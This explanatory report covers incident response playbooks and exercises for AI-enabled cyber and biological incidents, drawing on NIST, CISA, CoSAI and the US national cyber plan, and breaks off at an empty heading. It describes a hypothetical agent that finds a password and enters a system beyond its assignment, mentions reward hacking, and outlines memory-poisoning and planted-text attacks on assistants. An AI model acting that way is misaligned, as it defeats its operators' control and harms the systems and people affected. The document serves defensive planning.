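# Response playbooks for AI-enabled cyber and biological incidents: what they contain and how they are tested

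## What a response playbook is and which AI incidents it must cover

A response playbook is a document that sets out in advance the steps, roles and decisions for handling one kind of emergency. Computer security teams write playbooks for ransomware and stolen passwords, and health departments write them for outbreaks. AI systems can now write software, operate computers and answer expert questions in biology, so the organisations that build and use them also need playbooks for AI-enabled incidents, in which an AI system materially helps an attacker or carries out harmful actions itself.

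Much of the vocabulary comes from three US government bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes technical guidance that private organisations can choose to follow. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian federal agencies defend their networks. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) supplies the usual names for the kinds of rehearsal. A playbook is useful only if its instructions fit the event and people can carry them out in time. An organisation finds out whether its playbook meets both conditions in a rehearsal or a real emergency.

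### Plan, playbook and runbook

Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a model that operates software by itself over many steps) fix bugs in its code. The agent logs in with an access key, a string of characters that works as its password. The company's monitoring software then flags a login with that key from an unfamiliar server.

The company's response plan is its general document for all emergencies. It names the head of security as the person in charge, lists who may disconnect which systems, and requires a lawyer to approve statements to customers. None of it is specific to AI agents. The playbook for compromised agent keys covers only that kind of incident. It sets out who confirms the alert, when to suspend the agent, which records to copy, and whom to call. The runbook covers a single task within that playbook, revoking the key. It gives the on-call engineer the commands in order, a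 list of the services that will stop working once the key is revoked, and a way to check that the old key no longer works. If the company changes cloud supplier, the runbook becomes useless, but the plan might not need any changes.

Real documents use these words more loosely. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST guidance, treats a playbook as one format for writing down procedures, which can make them easier to use. It accepts that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation, and recommends covering the most common types of incident first, along with important tasks that may become urgent in an emergency, such as redeploying the system through which everyone logs in. For most organisations an AI agent out of control is not yet a common incident, so the better reason to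 prepare for one is that staff may need to cut off the agent's access urgently, without time to work out how.

### The parts of a playbook

Most playbooks have roughly the same parts. For the imaginary company they might look like this:

| Part | Entry in the playbook for a compromised agent key |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | Any use of the key from a machine the company does not recognise |
| Severity level | High if the key opens customer data, otherwise medium |
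| Roles and deputies | The security engineer on call leads; a named deputy takes over after ten minutes without an answer |
| Decision authority | The lead may suspend the agent alone; only the head of security may take the code store offline |
| First actions | Suspend the agent, revoke the key, block the unfamiliar server |
| Evidence to keep | The agent's instructions and action log, login records, a copy of the machine's memory |
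| People to notify | The company's lawyer, the AI supplier, affected customers, any regulator the law names |
| Conditions for recovery | The agent has a new key, and engineers have checked the code for changes |
| Review | An after-action report, with a named person responsible for each correction |

A playbook's trigger determines whether responders use it. CISA wrote its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) for civilian federal agencies under a presidential order. They apply to confirmed malicious activity when an agency has declared a major incident or cannot yet reasonably rule one out. This includes an intruder moving from machine to machine, but not an employee clicking on a fraudulent email without further consequences.

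Playbooks need severity levels because there are too few responders to handle every incident at once. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. They suggest ranking them by factors such as the importance of the affected system, the harm to operations and data, how far the attacker has got, and how hard recovery will be. They also distinguish escalation, which usually means adding resources or changing the timetable, from elevation, which means involving more senior managers. If a playbook treats these as one step, responders may call in an executive when they need more engineers.

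A vague playbook causes the most delay when it leaves unclear who has authority to act. NIST recommends that organisations state in their policy which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, and notes that senior leaders may keep the decision to shut down critical services. A leader who keeps that decision needs a deputy. CISA asks each agency for a primary and a secondary contact for continuity planning, with telephone numbers as well as email addresses.

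The first actions usually aim at containment, which means stopping an incident from spreading before anyone fully understands its cause. CISA lists isolating affected systems, blocking unauthorised access, changing administrators' passwords and replacing secret keys. An intruder who notices that containment is only partly done may switch to methods the defenders have not found, so CISA recommends telling users about compromised machines by telephone instead of email. But the intruder still has access while defenders map the intrusion. Haste can also destroy evidence, because a computer loses the contents of its working memory when it is switched off, and CISA tells agencies to copy both memory and disk when a machine needs forensic study.

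Some containment is too urgent for this weighing-up and requires pre-authorised actions, which staff or software may take at once because somebody has already made the decision. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software automatically quarantine malicious files or move an infected machine to an isolated network, and letting internet and cloud providers act on an organisation's behalf against certain attacks. They want human responders to still be able to choose containment measures themselves. They also suggest considering how long each measure will last, because some emergency workarounds have to be removed within hours.

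A playbook needs to set conditions for recovery because pressure to reopen builds quickly. CISA wants an agency to account for every way the intruder could keep access, contain the activity sufficiently and collect all the evidence before it starts removing the intruder's traces. If new signs of compromise appear, the team returns to analysis. NIST also recommends checking backups before restoring from them, checking restored systems before returning them to service, and closing the incident with an after-action report.

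### From four phases to six functions

NIST long taught incident response as a cycle. Its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (SP 800-61 Revision 2; Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012) divided the work into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Lessons from the last phase fed the next round of preparation.

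Nelson and colleagues published a draft replacement on 3 April 2024 and the final Revision 3 on 3 April 2025. They abandoned the cycle because incidents had changed. In 2012, they write, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and organisations usually finished responding within a day or two, so a separate team could handle each one and review it afterwards. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so an organisation that waits until recovery ends to draw lessons may be attacked again first.

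Revision 3 therefore follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect now cover preparation, which includes setting policy, understanding the risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect covers finding and analysing possible attacks. Respond and Recover cover acting on an incident and restoring what it damaged. The old post-incident phase becomes Improvement, a category within Identify that takes in lessons from all six functions at any time.

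Nelson and colleagues no longer explain how to carry out each step, because they consider the details too changeable and too different between organisations for one fixed publication. For examples, they refer readers to CISA's 2021 playbooks, which are built on the four-phase cycle of 2012. Some practitioners also still refer to that cycle. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, described SP 800-61 as a four-phase lifecycle in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme of a May 2026 workshop. Anyone writing an AI playbook today will probably meet both schemes, at least until NIST decides what to change in SP 800-61 for AI.

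### Tool, target or source

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for the same workshop, proposes two categories of AI incident, attacks on an AI system and harm caused by the use or failure of one. The second category combines a criminal who asks a model for help with a model that goes wrong unprompted. A playbook has to separate these cases, because only the first involves a person whose access can be cut off. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) instead sorts incidents by the AI's role: victim, deceiver, or multiplier of somebody's effort. Its deceivers and multipliers serve an attacker or a defender, which leaves no obvious place for a system that does harm on nobody's behalf. Three different roles cover these cases better: the attacker's tool, the target, and the source of the harmful action.

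In some incidents, AI is the attacker's tool. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state that uses several accounts with an AI provider to run offensive cyber operations. As in any intrusion, the organisation under attack must first decide whether to shut the intruder out now or keep watching until it has found all the intruder's points of access, though it may have less time to decide. The provider must first decide whether to close the accounts, which would alert the attackers, or keep watching them while it warns the victims. Their biological example is a criminal who uses a model to help create a biological weapon. In this case there is no network to isolate. The provider has a record of conversations and may know little about what the person has done elsewhere, so it must first decide whether the record justifies contacting the authorities, and which one to contact.

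An AI system can itself be the target of an attack. For example, an attacker might plant false documents in the collection that a company's AI assistant consults. Saul describes the choice responders then face between stopping an agent in the middle of its work, returning to an earlier version of the model, and isolating the document collection while other systems still depend on it. In the same programme, Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, an AI security company, argues that containment for agents has to limit their permissions, whereas older plans cut off parts of a network. In a biological incident, a health department's outbreak-detection model might receive falsified data. The department would first have to decide whether to keep trusting the model's alerts or fall back on reports from doctors and laboratories.

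An AI agent can itself be the source of an incident. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks limits its operator set. For example, an agent assigned to repair one program might find a password and use it to enter a system outside its assignment. Responders must first decide whether to stop the agent at once, and who may order it, since an abrupt stop can leave systems half-changed and erase information investigators need. The trigger in CISA's 2021 playbook fits such a case badly. It requires confirmed malicious activity, and CISA excludes incidents that seem to result only from unintentional behaviour, so an agency could reasonably conclude that its main playbook does not apply.

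Biological incidents fit the malfunction category less well. Raunak and Cihon's examples of malfunction include invented facts and reward hacking, in which a model meets its stated goal in a way its designers did not want. None of their examples is biological. The nearest case would be an AI agent that runs laboratory equipment and departs from the approved procedure. The laboratory's safety officer would first have to decide whether to halt the work and secure the room.

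Responders may not know the AI's role when the alarm goes off. In the imaginary company, a thief may have taken the agent's key, or the agent may have opened a session on an outside server by itself. The playbook's first action should suit both cases, as suspending the agent's permissions and revoking the key does. Responders then need records to find out which happened. James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, describes AI infrastructure in his workshop abstract as short-lived and often unlogged, and Lambros warns that investigations fail unless someone has already recorded the conditions needed to reproduce the agent's behaviour. Both men work for companies that sell security products, and their abstracts contain no measurements. Their practical point is still hard to dispute, because responders can't collect logs that were never kept.

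Cyber and biological incidents also unfold at different speeds. An intruder with a valid key can copy data within minutes, and even a slow intrusion may do damage within days. An outbreak can spread for days or weeks before anyone recognises it, because infected people may feel well at first, early symptoms often resemble ordinary illness, and a health department needs several reports before it can see a pattern. Cyber playbooks therefore rely on pre-authorised actions, while biological ones rely on triggers that let officials act on limited evidence. If a model helped cause the outbreak, its provider may have a warning sign well before the first patient sees a doctor.

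### Kinds of rehearsal

FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* divides exercises into discussions and operations. The most common discussion format in this field is the tabletop exercise, in which a facilitator describes an emergency and participants talk through what each of them would do, without operating real systems. In more advanced versions, the facilitator adds new information, called injects, that changes the situation during the exercise.

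A tabletop is good at exposing confusion, such as when the engineer on call believes she can suspend the agent but the head of security believes only he can. It reveals very little about how quickly responders could act or whether their technical steps would work, because a player revokes the key just by announcing it. The US Army Corps of Engineers pamphlet *EP 1110-2-13* describes the tabletop as a low-stress event with little attention to real time and frequent chances to pause for discussion. Responders will not have time for those pauses in a cyber incident that lasts minutes.

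In a functional exercise, teams use their real procedures and tools to respond to simulated events in real time. Controllers work from a scripted list of events, and other staff play outside parties. The exercise can show that the deputy did not answer, that two teams each waited for the other, or that approval took forty minutes. It cannot show what would happen to the company's live services when the key stops working, because the environment is simulated. FEMA notes that the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated too.

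A full-scale exercise puts people and equipment in the field, usually from several agencies. NACCHO, the association of US county and city health officials, gives the example of firefighters decontaminating mock victims. These exercises can reveal shortages and transport problems that a discussion would not, and they suit a biological emergency better than a cyber intrusion that engineers handle from their desks. They need more support than any other format. Because the organisers choose the scenario, a good result is weak evidence of how well responders would handle an event the organisers did not imagine.

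Smaller checks fill some of the gaps. A drill practises one function within one organisation. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (2006) uses the word "test" only for measuring whether a system works, for instance by cutting its power or checking whether a chain of emergency calls finishes within its time limit. The imaginary company could revoke a real key on a quiet morning to measure how long it takes, which it cannot do in a tabletop exercise.

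Organisations use different names for types of exercise. NIST counts a full-scale exercise as the largest kind of functional exercise, FEMA lists it separately, and some organisations call any discussion a "tabletop". A company or government that reports exercising its AI playbook therefore tells readers little unless it also says whether participants used a real system and whether they worked under time pressure.

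## A company playbook step by step: the Coalition for Secure AI framework

NIST's current guidance leaves the individual steps of a response to each organisation. Companies can find such steps for AI systems in the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). CoSAI is an industry group that works under OASIS Open, an international standards consortium. Adkins and Venables (2024), two security executives at Google, announced it in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has also issued an incident response guide for generative AI.

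CoSAI's board approved the framework on 27 October 2025, and OASIS Open made it public three weeks later in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). Employees of Trend Micro and Cisco led the work, with editors from companies including IBM, Microsoft and Lenovo. The framework is guidance, not a formal standard. CoSAI wrote it for security leaders, AI engineers, incident responders, compliance staff and project managers, and suggests different chapters for each group.

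### Five classes of incident

CoSAI sorts incidents mainly by the part of the AI system they involve:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example from CoSAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Someone corrupts, steals or alters the data a system uses | Fake reviews in the training data make a model favour certain products |
| Model | Someone copies the model, extracts private data from it or plants hidden behaviour in it | An attacker reconstructs medical histories from a model's answers |
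| Deployment | Inputs or outside documents make a running system misbehave, or an agent acts unexpectedly | Text planted in a source makes an assistant disclose restricted information |
| Infrastructure | Someone breaks into, overloads or exploits the software around the model | A flood of requests disrupts a translation service |
| User interaction | People put a model's output to harmful use | Criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails |

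This classification helps a responder decide whom to call, since a corrupted dataset and a flooded server need different specialists. It is less helpful for deciding whether there is an attacker at all. In most entries the AI is the target, and in a few in the last class it is an attacker's tool. Only one entry, "Rogue Agentic AI", covers an agent that causes harm by itself, and its example is an agent that closes a curtain when a user says "thanks". A control incident in which an agent enters another company's servers would have to go under the same entry.

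The executive summary also uses a different scheme, with four groups. One group includes model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world data changes, which the five classes don't list. CoSAI directs security leaders to the summary and responders to the five classes, so leaders and responders could easily label the same event differently. A company that adopts the framework should pick one scheme before writing any triggers.

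### Who acts, the provider or the customer

Many companies use AI systems that another company runs. The customer can't change the underlying model, and the provider may not know what the customer's software did with an answer. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, safety training and standard safeguards, and for the security of the servers it runs on. Customers are responsible for what they feed into the model, filters in their own applications, monitoring compliance and detecting incidents.

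Nearly all of these duties concern prevention. The exception is incident detection, which falls to the customer, who may need the provider's records to do it. The division of duties does not specify who does what after detection. CoSAI advises companies to agree on this in their contracts, and in May 2026 it released a separate framework on shared responsibility.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with specialists, gives more concrete examples of what to do in an emergency. The customer can disable the affected application or disconnect it from other systems. The provider can cut off access to the model, restrict what agents can do, or return to an earlier version known to be safe. A customer's playbook therefore needs the provider's emergency number and a fallback for the hours before the provider answers.

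### A false memory, from alert to closure

The framework contains six sample playbooks, five for attacks on AI systems and one for a theft of cloud credentials, which any company might face. One of the five deals with agents that store notes on past conversations and consult them later. An attacker who can only chat with such an agent may still be able to plant false notes, which the agent then uses when it answers other people. One of CoSAI's examples is a medical agent that gives wrong reasons for a treatment. Suppose a hospital runs such an assistant for its doctors.

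The playbook starts when monitoring software, which checks each new note, flags one that duplicates others, departs from their meaning or contains a suspicious chain of reasoning. The first containment step is to block access to the affected part of the memory and isolate the current session from users. The security team receives an alert only after that, with a copy of the memory, the activity logs and the attacker's suspected questions. Analysts compare the suspect notes with earlier harmless ones. They delete or relabel the false notes, and reset or retrain the agent if the attack changed how it plans. The playbook ends with an entry in the security database.

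CoSAI does not specify whether software or a person carries out the containment step. The hospital has to decide this beforehand, because a doctor could lose the assistant in the middle of a consultation. The playbook also has no branch for false alarms, so the steps for a flagged note go from analysis straight to deletion, even if the analysts conclude that the note was harmless. It also lacks the severity criteria and communication plan that CoSAI recommends elsewhere for every playbook.

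The general chapters fill in some of what is missing, starting with the records. CoSAI wants a company to log:

- who used the system and when
- the full text of each question and answer
- the version of the model
- the documents the system retrieved and the tools it used
- a session number that links these records

Investigators also need the standing instructions that the company gave the model. In an ordinary intrusion, they can often rerun a malicious program to see what it does. But a model may answer the same question differently each time, so the original answer may be the only proof of what a doctor saw. These logs would hold patients' data and take up a lot of storage, and CoSAI accepts that companies will have to limit what they keep. It advises them to set those limits when they design the system.

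The memory playbook has no step for telling anyone outside the security team. A separate chapter warns that leaks of personal data from AI systems can fall under breach-notification laws, but leaves the details to lawyers. For the hospital, it is probably more urgent to notify the doctors who received wrong answers before the containment step. The triage guidance includes identifying affected users, but the playbook has no step for finding them.

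Recovery also needs a check that the playbook leaves out. In its general workflow, CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack after the repair, restoring service in phases with closer monitoring, and getting approval from senior staff at the main stages. Because the agent's answers vary, one failed attempt to reproduce the attack proves little, so the hospital should repeat the test many times. It should also find out when the first false note appeared, because restoring a backup from after that date would put the note back.

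Set beside the credential-theft playbook from the same collection, the memory playbook differs at almost every stage:

| Stage | Theft of cloud credentials | False notes in an agent's memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Unusual requests to cloud services and storage | Notes with altered, duplicated or suspicious content |
| First containment | Isolate the machine and revoke its keys | Block part of the memory and isolate the session |
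| Investigation | Find out what data left, when and to where | Compare suspect notes with harmless ones |
| Repair | Remove excessive permissions | Delete or relabel notes, then reset or retrain the agent if necessary |
| Outside notice | Regulators and affected customers | None |

A hospital with only the older kind of playbook would revoke accounts and isolate machines while the assistant went on using the false notes. The attacker doesn't need a stolen key for this attack and can log out long before the harm begins. The older playbook is better on notifying outside parties, though, and the hospital could copy that step into the other.

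CoSAI presents the samples in CACAO, a format that lets security software read a playbook and carry out some of its steps. The memory playbook isn't ready for that, because it uses step types missing from the framework's own list of CACAO step types and its steps contain no commands. The company would still have to write runbooks from this outline.

### When the AI belongs to the attacker

All five AI playbooks assume that the company under attack runs the AI system. If the attacker runs it, responders cannot block its memory or restore an earlier version of the model. The user-interaction class includes malicious software and fraudulent emails written with AI, but none of the sample playbooks covers them, and the scope statement at the end of the framework excludes both, along with deepfakes. A company has to adapt its ordinary intrusion playbook instead.

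Much of that playbook can stay as it is, since revoking a stolen password works just as well against an AI agent as against a person. But responders may have much less time, because an agent can try many machines at once and continue through the night. Companies can save time by pre-authorising more steps that are easy to reverse, such as suspending one account or disconnecting one laptop.

Attackers can also use AI to impersonate colleagues. Suppose the engineer on call has suspended an account, and a caller who sounds like the head of security tells her to restore it. CISA's 2021 advice to use the telephone when an intruder may be reading email does not protect her. The playbook should include an instruction to hang up and call the head of security on a number she already has, preferably on paper, because an intruder may have changed the online directory.

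Verifying a requester's identity takes minutes, so it makes sense to require it mainly before actions that would help an intruder, such as restoring access or resetting a password. Staff could still contain the incident first and verify afterwards. An impostor might exploit this to talk them into a needless shutdown, which is another reason to pre-authorise only steps that staff can quickly undo.

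### Do playbooks work when people use them?

Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022), in *How Ready is Your Ready?*, knew of no earlier test of playbooks in a working security team. They ran two studies, one with a network defence centre that looked after 600 user accounts and one with a team of 28 software developers. Neither organisation had used playbooks before.

In the first study, in late 2019, twelve employees each wrote two playbooks after short introductory sessions, one for password guessing and one for the misuse of valid login details. Each employee used NIST's 2012 guide for one playbook and a flowchart method from US government agencies and Johns Hopkins University for the other. The flowcharts took 33 minutes on average and the NIST playbooks 42. Three outside experts judged 11 of the 24 playbooks not detailed enough for real use. Most lacked at least some essential communications,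 such as whom to contact and how. Seven left out steps that the response depended on, such as checking whether an alert was a false alarm, and the false-memory playbook has a similar gap.

Experience didn't help the writers much. The experts considered one playbook wrong because its steps were in an order that could lose information. Its writer had more than ten years in security, though little of it in network defence. 14 of the 24 playbooks had only one reviewer, so the exact counts are less reliable than the pattern.

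For the second study, the researchers picked two of the highest-scoring playbooks and had the network defence centre adopt them. After three weeks of purchasing and approvals, an engineer built the alert screen that the playbooks required in an hour. An insider then staged three unannounced attacks. Stevens and colleagues counted a response as successful if it took less than 140 minutes, the time many attackers needed to extend their access, according to a 2019 industry report.

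The first attack was password guessing. Two experienced employees noticed it after 10 and 12 minutes and dealt with it within an hour. A junior technician missed the alert at least 19 times, recognised it only after 14 days, and then lost more time reading both playbooks to find out which applied. In the second attack, which used valid login details, an experienced employee finished responding in 65 minutes. The junior technician had noticed nothing after 11 days, when the researchers ended the exercise.

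The experienced staff mostly credited their own knowledge, and one complained that "looking at the playbook just slowed me down". So the playbooks added little for the people who could follow them, and the person who most needed help never got as far as opening one in the second attack.

The centre then rewrote both playbooks, adding exact commands, click-by-click instructions, a table of contents and lists of what to report to whom. Staff also talked through the scenarios in a tabletop exercise, and managers encouraged junior staff to ask senior colleagues for help. In the third attack, which again used valid login details, the junior technician noticed the alert in 3 minutes and finished in 90. An employee who had joined two weeks earlier noticed it in 5 minutes and finished in 104.

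That is a very large improvement, but it's hard to know what caused it because the centre had changed the playbooks, training and mentoring together, and the junior technician had already been through two exercises. The new employee had no such practice, so that result is more persuasive, but it comes from one person and there was no comparison group. I would probably give the most weight to the missed alerts, because improving later steps can't help someone who doesn't know that an incident has begun.

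The studies predate playbooks for AI systems, which could well perform worse. Stevens and colleagues chose familiar attacks and used some of the best playbooks they had. Repeated failed logins are much easier to recognise than a shift in the meaning of a note in an agent's memory. The 140-minute limit dates from when people carried out the intrusions. If an AI agent needed only an hour to extend its access, both successful responses in the third exercise would have come too late.

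More detail seems to help beginners, but Stevens and colleagues warn that too much could slow responders down, and suggest linking to separate instructions. Suppliers update AI systems often, so click-by-click instructions may also go out of date within months. These are reasons to keep the playbook short and put detailed instructions in separate runbooks, provided that somebody has the job of updating them. A year after the study, the network defence centre had written seven more playbooks and used them in monthly training, but had not run another exercise.

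### Testing a playbook in an hour

More than four years after that study, Gekker and colleagues still list testing AI playbooks as future work. In their July 2026 agenda, they call for standard playbooks for providers, customers and regulators, and for empirical studies and operational exercises to validate them before wide adoption. The specialists they consulted ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several recommendations could benefit those companies, but they don't name playbooks as an example.

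CISA reports that two tabletop exercises helped it refine its AI playbook. CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises and drills that measure response times. It offers no evidence that responders can follow its samples.

A company can begin with a smaller exercise. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a 60-minute role-play from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. A data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool that officials are relying on to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is genuine. Participants have to decide what to do about the tool. The slides report no results, so they are not evidence that such exercises work.

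Nobody attacks the tool in this scenario, so it usefully complements CoSAI's samples. In-Q-Tel and a partner examined 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and classed 95% as unintentional. That share may be too high because victims often keep attacks quiet, and the data predate current AI agents. Even so, a company that prepares only for attackers would be unprepared for most of these incidents.

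Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into service. Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and the plan sets out what to do with the system in the meantime. The hospital's plan might have doctors go back to reading the records themselves.

The hospital could test its false-memory playbook in the same hour. The facilitator announces the alert and asks who may block the assistant's memory. In the first inject, the facilitator says the flagged note was harmless, which shows that the playbook has no branch for false alarms. In the second, someone who sounds like the head of security calls and asks the team to restore the assistant. Like any tabletop exercise, this would not show whether a junior technician would notice the alert on an ordinary morning. To find out, the hospital would have to send an unannounced test alert to the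 real screen and time the response.

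## The US government's cyber plans and CISA's AI playbook

A hospital under attack can disconnect its own machines, but it can't see what the intruder is doing at other hospitals or arrest anyone. The US government has a national plan for cyber incidents too large for one organisation, and CISA has a separate playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. The national plan gives each federal agency a fairly clear job, but it is less clear how the agencies would keep up with an AI agent or what role the agent's supplier would play.

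### Who does what in a national response

The plan is based on the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), or PPD-41. The directive covers any cyber incident, meaning an event on or through a computer network that puts computers, their data or the equipment they control at risk. Federal agencies coordinate more closely in a significant cyber incident, which is one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

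Neither definition requires an attacker, and the directive's opening lists malfunction and human error among the dangers to networks. An AI agent that enters another company's servers without being told to could therefore trigger a national response. CISA's 2021 playbooks, by contrast, cover only malicious activity.

The directive splits the federal response into three kinds of work that go on at the same time, each with a lead agency. The organisation under attack does a fourth kind:

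| Work | Who leads | What it might involve at a hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat response | The FBI, for the Department of Justice | Collecting evidence, identifying the intruder, freezing a ransom payment |
| Asset response | CISA | Helping to close the way in, finding other hospitals with the same weakness |
| Intelligence support | The Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Working out whether a foreign state is involved |
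| Running the organisation's own response | The hospital | Keeping wards open, telling patients and staff, meeting legal duties |

Military and intelligence networks have their own leads. For a private organisation, the federal government typically plays no part in the last row, and it generally leaves the organisation to notify other affected companies and the public. Hospitals may be more willing to call the FBI if they know that agents won't announce the intrusion for them. But the intruder could reach another hospital while the first hospital's lawyers are still working on a statement. CISA can warn others at risk in the meantime, but federal responders have to safeguard the details of the incident as far as the law permits.

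Two groups coordinate the federal response to cyber incidents. The Cyber Response Group sets policy from the White House. Its chair is the president's cybersecurity coordinator or an equivalent successor, according to the White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination*. The Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings together the agencies responding to a single incident. The White House or the Cyber Response Group can order its creation, and any two agencies that regularly attend the Cyber Response Group can request it.

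The coordination group cannot give orders, and each agency keeps control of its own staff and equipment. Disputes that the group cannot settle go to the White House. Nobody below the president is in charge of the whole national response, whereas a company's response plan can name one person to lead. This probably makes sense for agencies with different legal powers, but it could make a dispute between the FBI and CISA slow to resolve.

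### Six levels, from White to Black

Federal agencies grade cyber incidents on a six-level scale. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, summarises the levels for *Newsweek*, and a draft update of the national plan sets out what happens at each stage:

| Level | What it means | Federal coordination under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, White | Unconfirmed or insignificant | Ordinary monitoring |
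| 1, Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | Ordinary agency work |
| 2, Yellow | Could have wider consequences | The national plan starts to apply, with some of its groups if needed |
| 3, Orange | Likely to have a measurable impact on national security, public safety or the economy | A significant incident, which typically calls for the full plan |
| 4, Red | Severe, with significant consequences expected | The full plan |
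| 5, Black | An imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives | The full plan |

The high-level response therefore starts at Level 3. The scale measures consequences, so the use of AI doesn't raise an incident's level by itself. An AI agent's theft of one clinic's billing records would rank below an attack in which a person used a stolen password to shut down a regional hospital network.

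Under CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), the agencies in the Cyber Response Group decide an incident's severity level by consensus, and the National Security Council decides if they disagree. The agencies consider the impact on the country, intelligence about the threat, the geopolitical situation, and advice from the agency responsible for the affected sector. CISA describes the scale as a qualitative baseline for discussion. It has no calculated score, so two competent officials could reasonably rate the same attack differently.

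The numbers can also confuse people from other parts of government. An annex to the 2016 *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* sets the cyber scale beside the federal disaster centre's activation levels, which run in the opposite direction, so Level 1 means the gravest kind of disaster but a minor cyber incident. Both scales would be in use during an attack on hospitals, so it would help if officials gave the colour as well as the number.

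### What the 2024 draft changes

CISA published the draft, the first update since 2016, in December 2024. Federal News Network's *CISA lays out how agencies, industry should respond to major cyber incidents* notes that the old plan predates CISA. The draft names CISA as responsible for asset response, which PPD-41 had assigned to an office in the Department of Homeland Security. It also gives a formal role to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the partnership through which CISA works with companies and foreign governments.

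The draft divides incident response into a detection phase and a response phase, and lists for each the decisions officials face, the information they need and who decides. This differs from NIST's old four phases and its newer six functions. CISA stresses that the plan is not a step-by-step procedure, because every incident is different. It is the national equivalent of a company's response plan, and each agency still has to write its own playbooks.

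The main chapters don't mention AI, but CISA promises regular revisions and further documents for particular sectors and contingencies, which could cover it.

The government does not appear to have adopted the draft. CISA labelled it pre-decisional, meaning it did not represent the government's final position. The consultation ended on 14 February 2025, later than the planned date of 15 January. A copy of CISA's web page from August 2025 still had no final version, and Matthews was still calling it a draft in 2026. PPD-41 and the 2016 plan are therefore the safer guide to what agencies have formally agreed, although the draft gives a better idea of how CISA expects to work.

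In the draft, CISA expected the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, to study major incidents and recommend improvements. Weeks later, in January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members. A separate review of the response is still formally required after any incident for which agencies formed a coordination group. The chair of the Cyber Response Group must order that review and a report within 30 days.

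### An invented attack on hospitals, level by level

Suppose criminals direct an AI agent to break into hospitals and demand money. The times below are invented, and the federal steps follow the draft.

Suppose a hospital's monitoring software flags a login from an unfamiliar country. Nobody has confirmed an intrusion, so this is Level 0. The hospital's technicians follow their own playbook and may also report the login to CISA, which encourages organisations to send what they know immediately and add to it later.

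By four o'clock the technicians have confirmed that someone copied files from the billing office. The damage seems confined to one hospital, which makes the incident Level 1. The hospital calls the FBI's local field office, ideally an agent its staff already know. CISA advises companies to build that relationship before an intrusion and to consider inviting the FBI to their tabletop exercises. The health sector's information-sharing centre, a private body that passes warnings among its members, can alert other hospitals.

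By eight o'clock three more hospitals have found the same intruder. All four hospitals use the same scheduling software, as do 60 others. The incident could now have wider consequences, so agencies grade it Level 2 and the draft plan starts to apply. CISA decides whether to convene a group for this incident through the JCDC, based on how many organisations are involved, how critical they are, and what those already working on the problem advise. The software supplier would be an obvious member, whether or not it belongs to the JCDC. The Department of Health and Human Services, which is responsible for the health sector, contributes its knowledge of hospitals.

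By noon, 20 hospitals in three states have cancelled operations and are turning ambulances away. This is Level 3, a significant cyber incident. The White House group takes up the policy questions, and the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group with the FBI, CISA, the intelligence centre and the health department. Each agency also activates its enhanced coordination procedures, assigning a leader, staff and working space to the incident.

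By evening the attackers have locked the records of all 64 hospitals, and patients across a large region are missing treatment. Agencies raise the incident to Level 4. The same agencies stay in the lead, but they may need more money and people. The Secretary of Homeland Security can open a dedicated fund for up to 120 days by declaring a significant incident under the Cyber Response and Recovery Act. The secretary must first consult the National Cyber Director and find that other resources are likely to be insufficient, and can later renew the declaration. A Level 4 grade does not open the fund without this declaration. State governors can also send in the National Guard.

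On Tuesday morning the intruder reaches the systems that control power at several large hospitals, putting patients' lives in immediate danger, which makes this a Level 5 incident. The Department of Defense can help if a lead agency asks and the department approves, or if the president orders it. Moving patients to safety falls under the general arrangements for domestic emergencies, not the cyber plan. Those arrangements have their own coordination group, the Unified Coordination Group.

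Some officials might have chosen Level 5 much earlier, since diverting even one ambulance can threaten an American life. CISA says they must also consider an incident's scope and scale. That is sensible, but it leaves the hardest judgement to people who are short of information and time.

### Where an AI agent strains the plan

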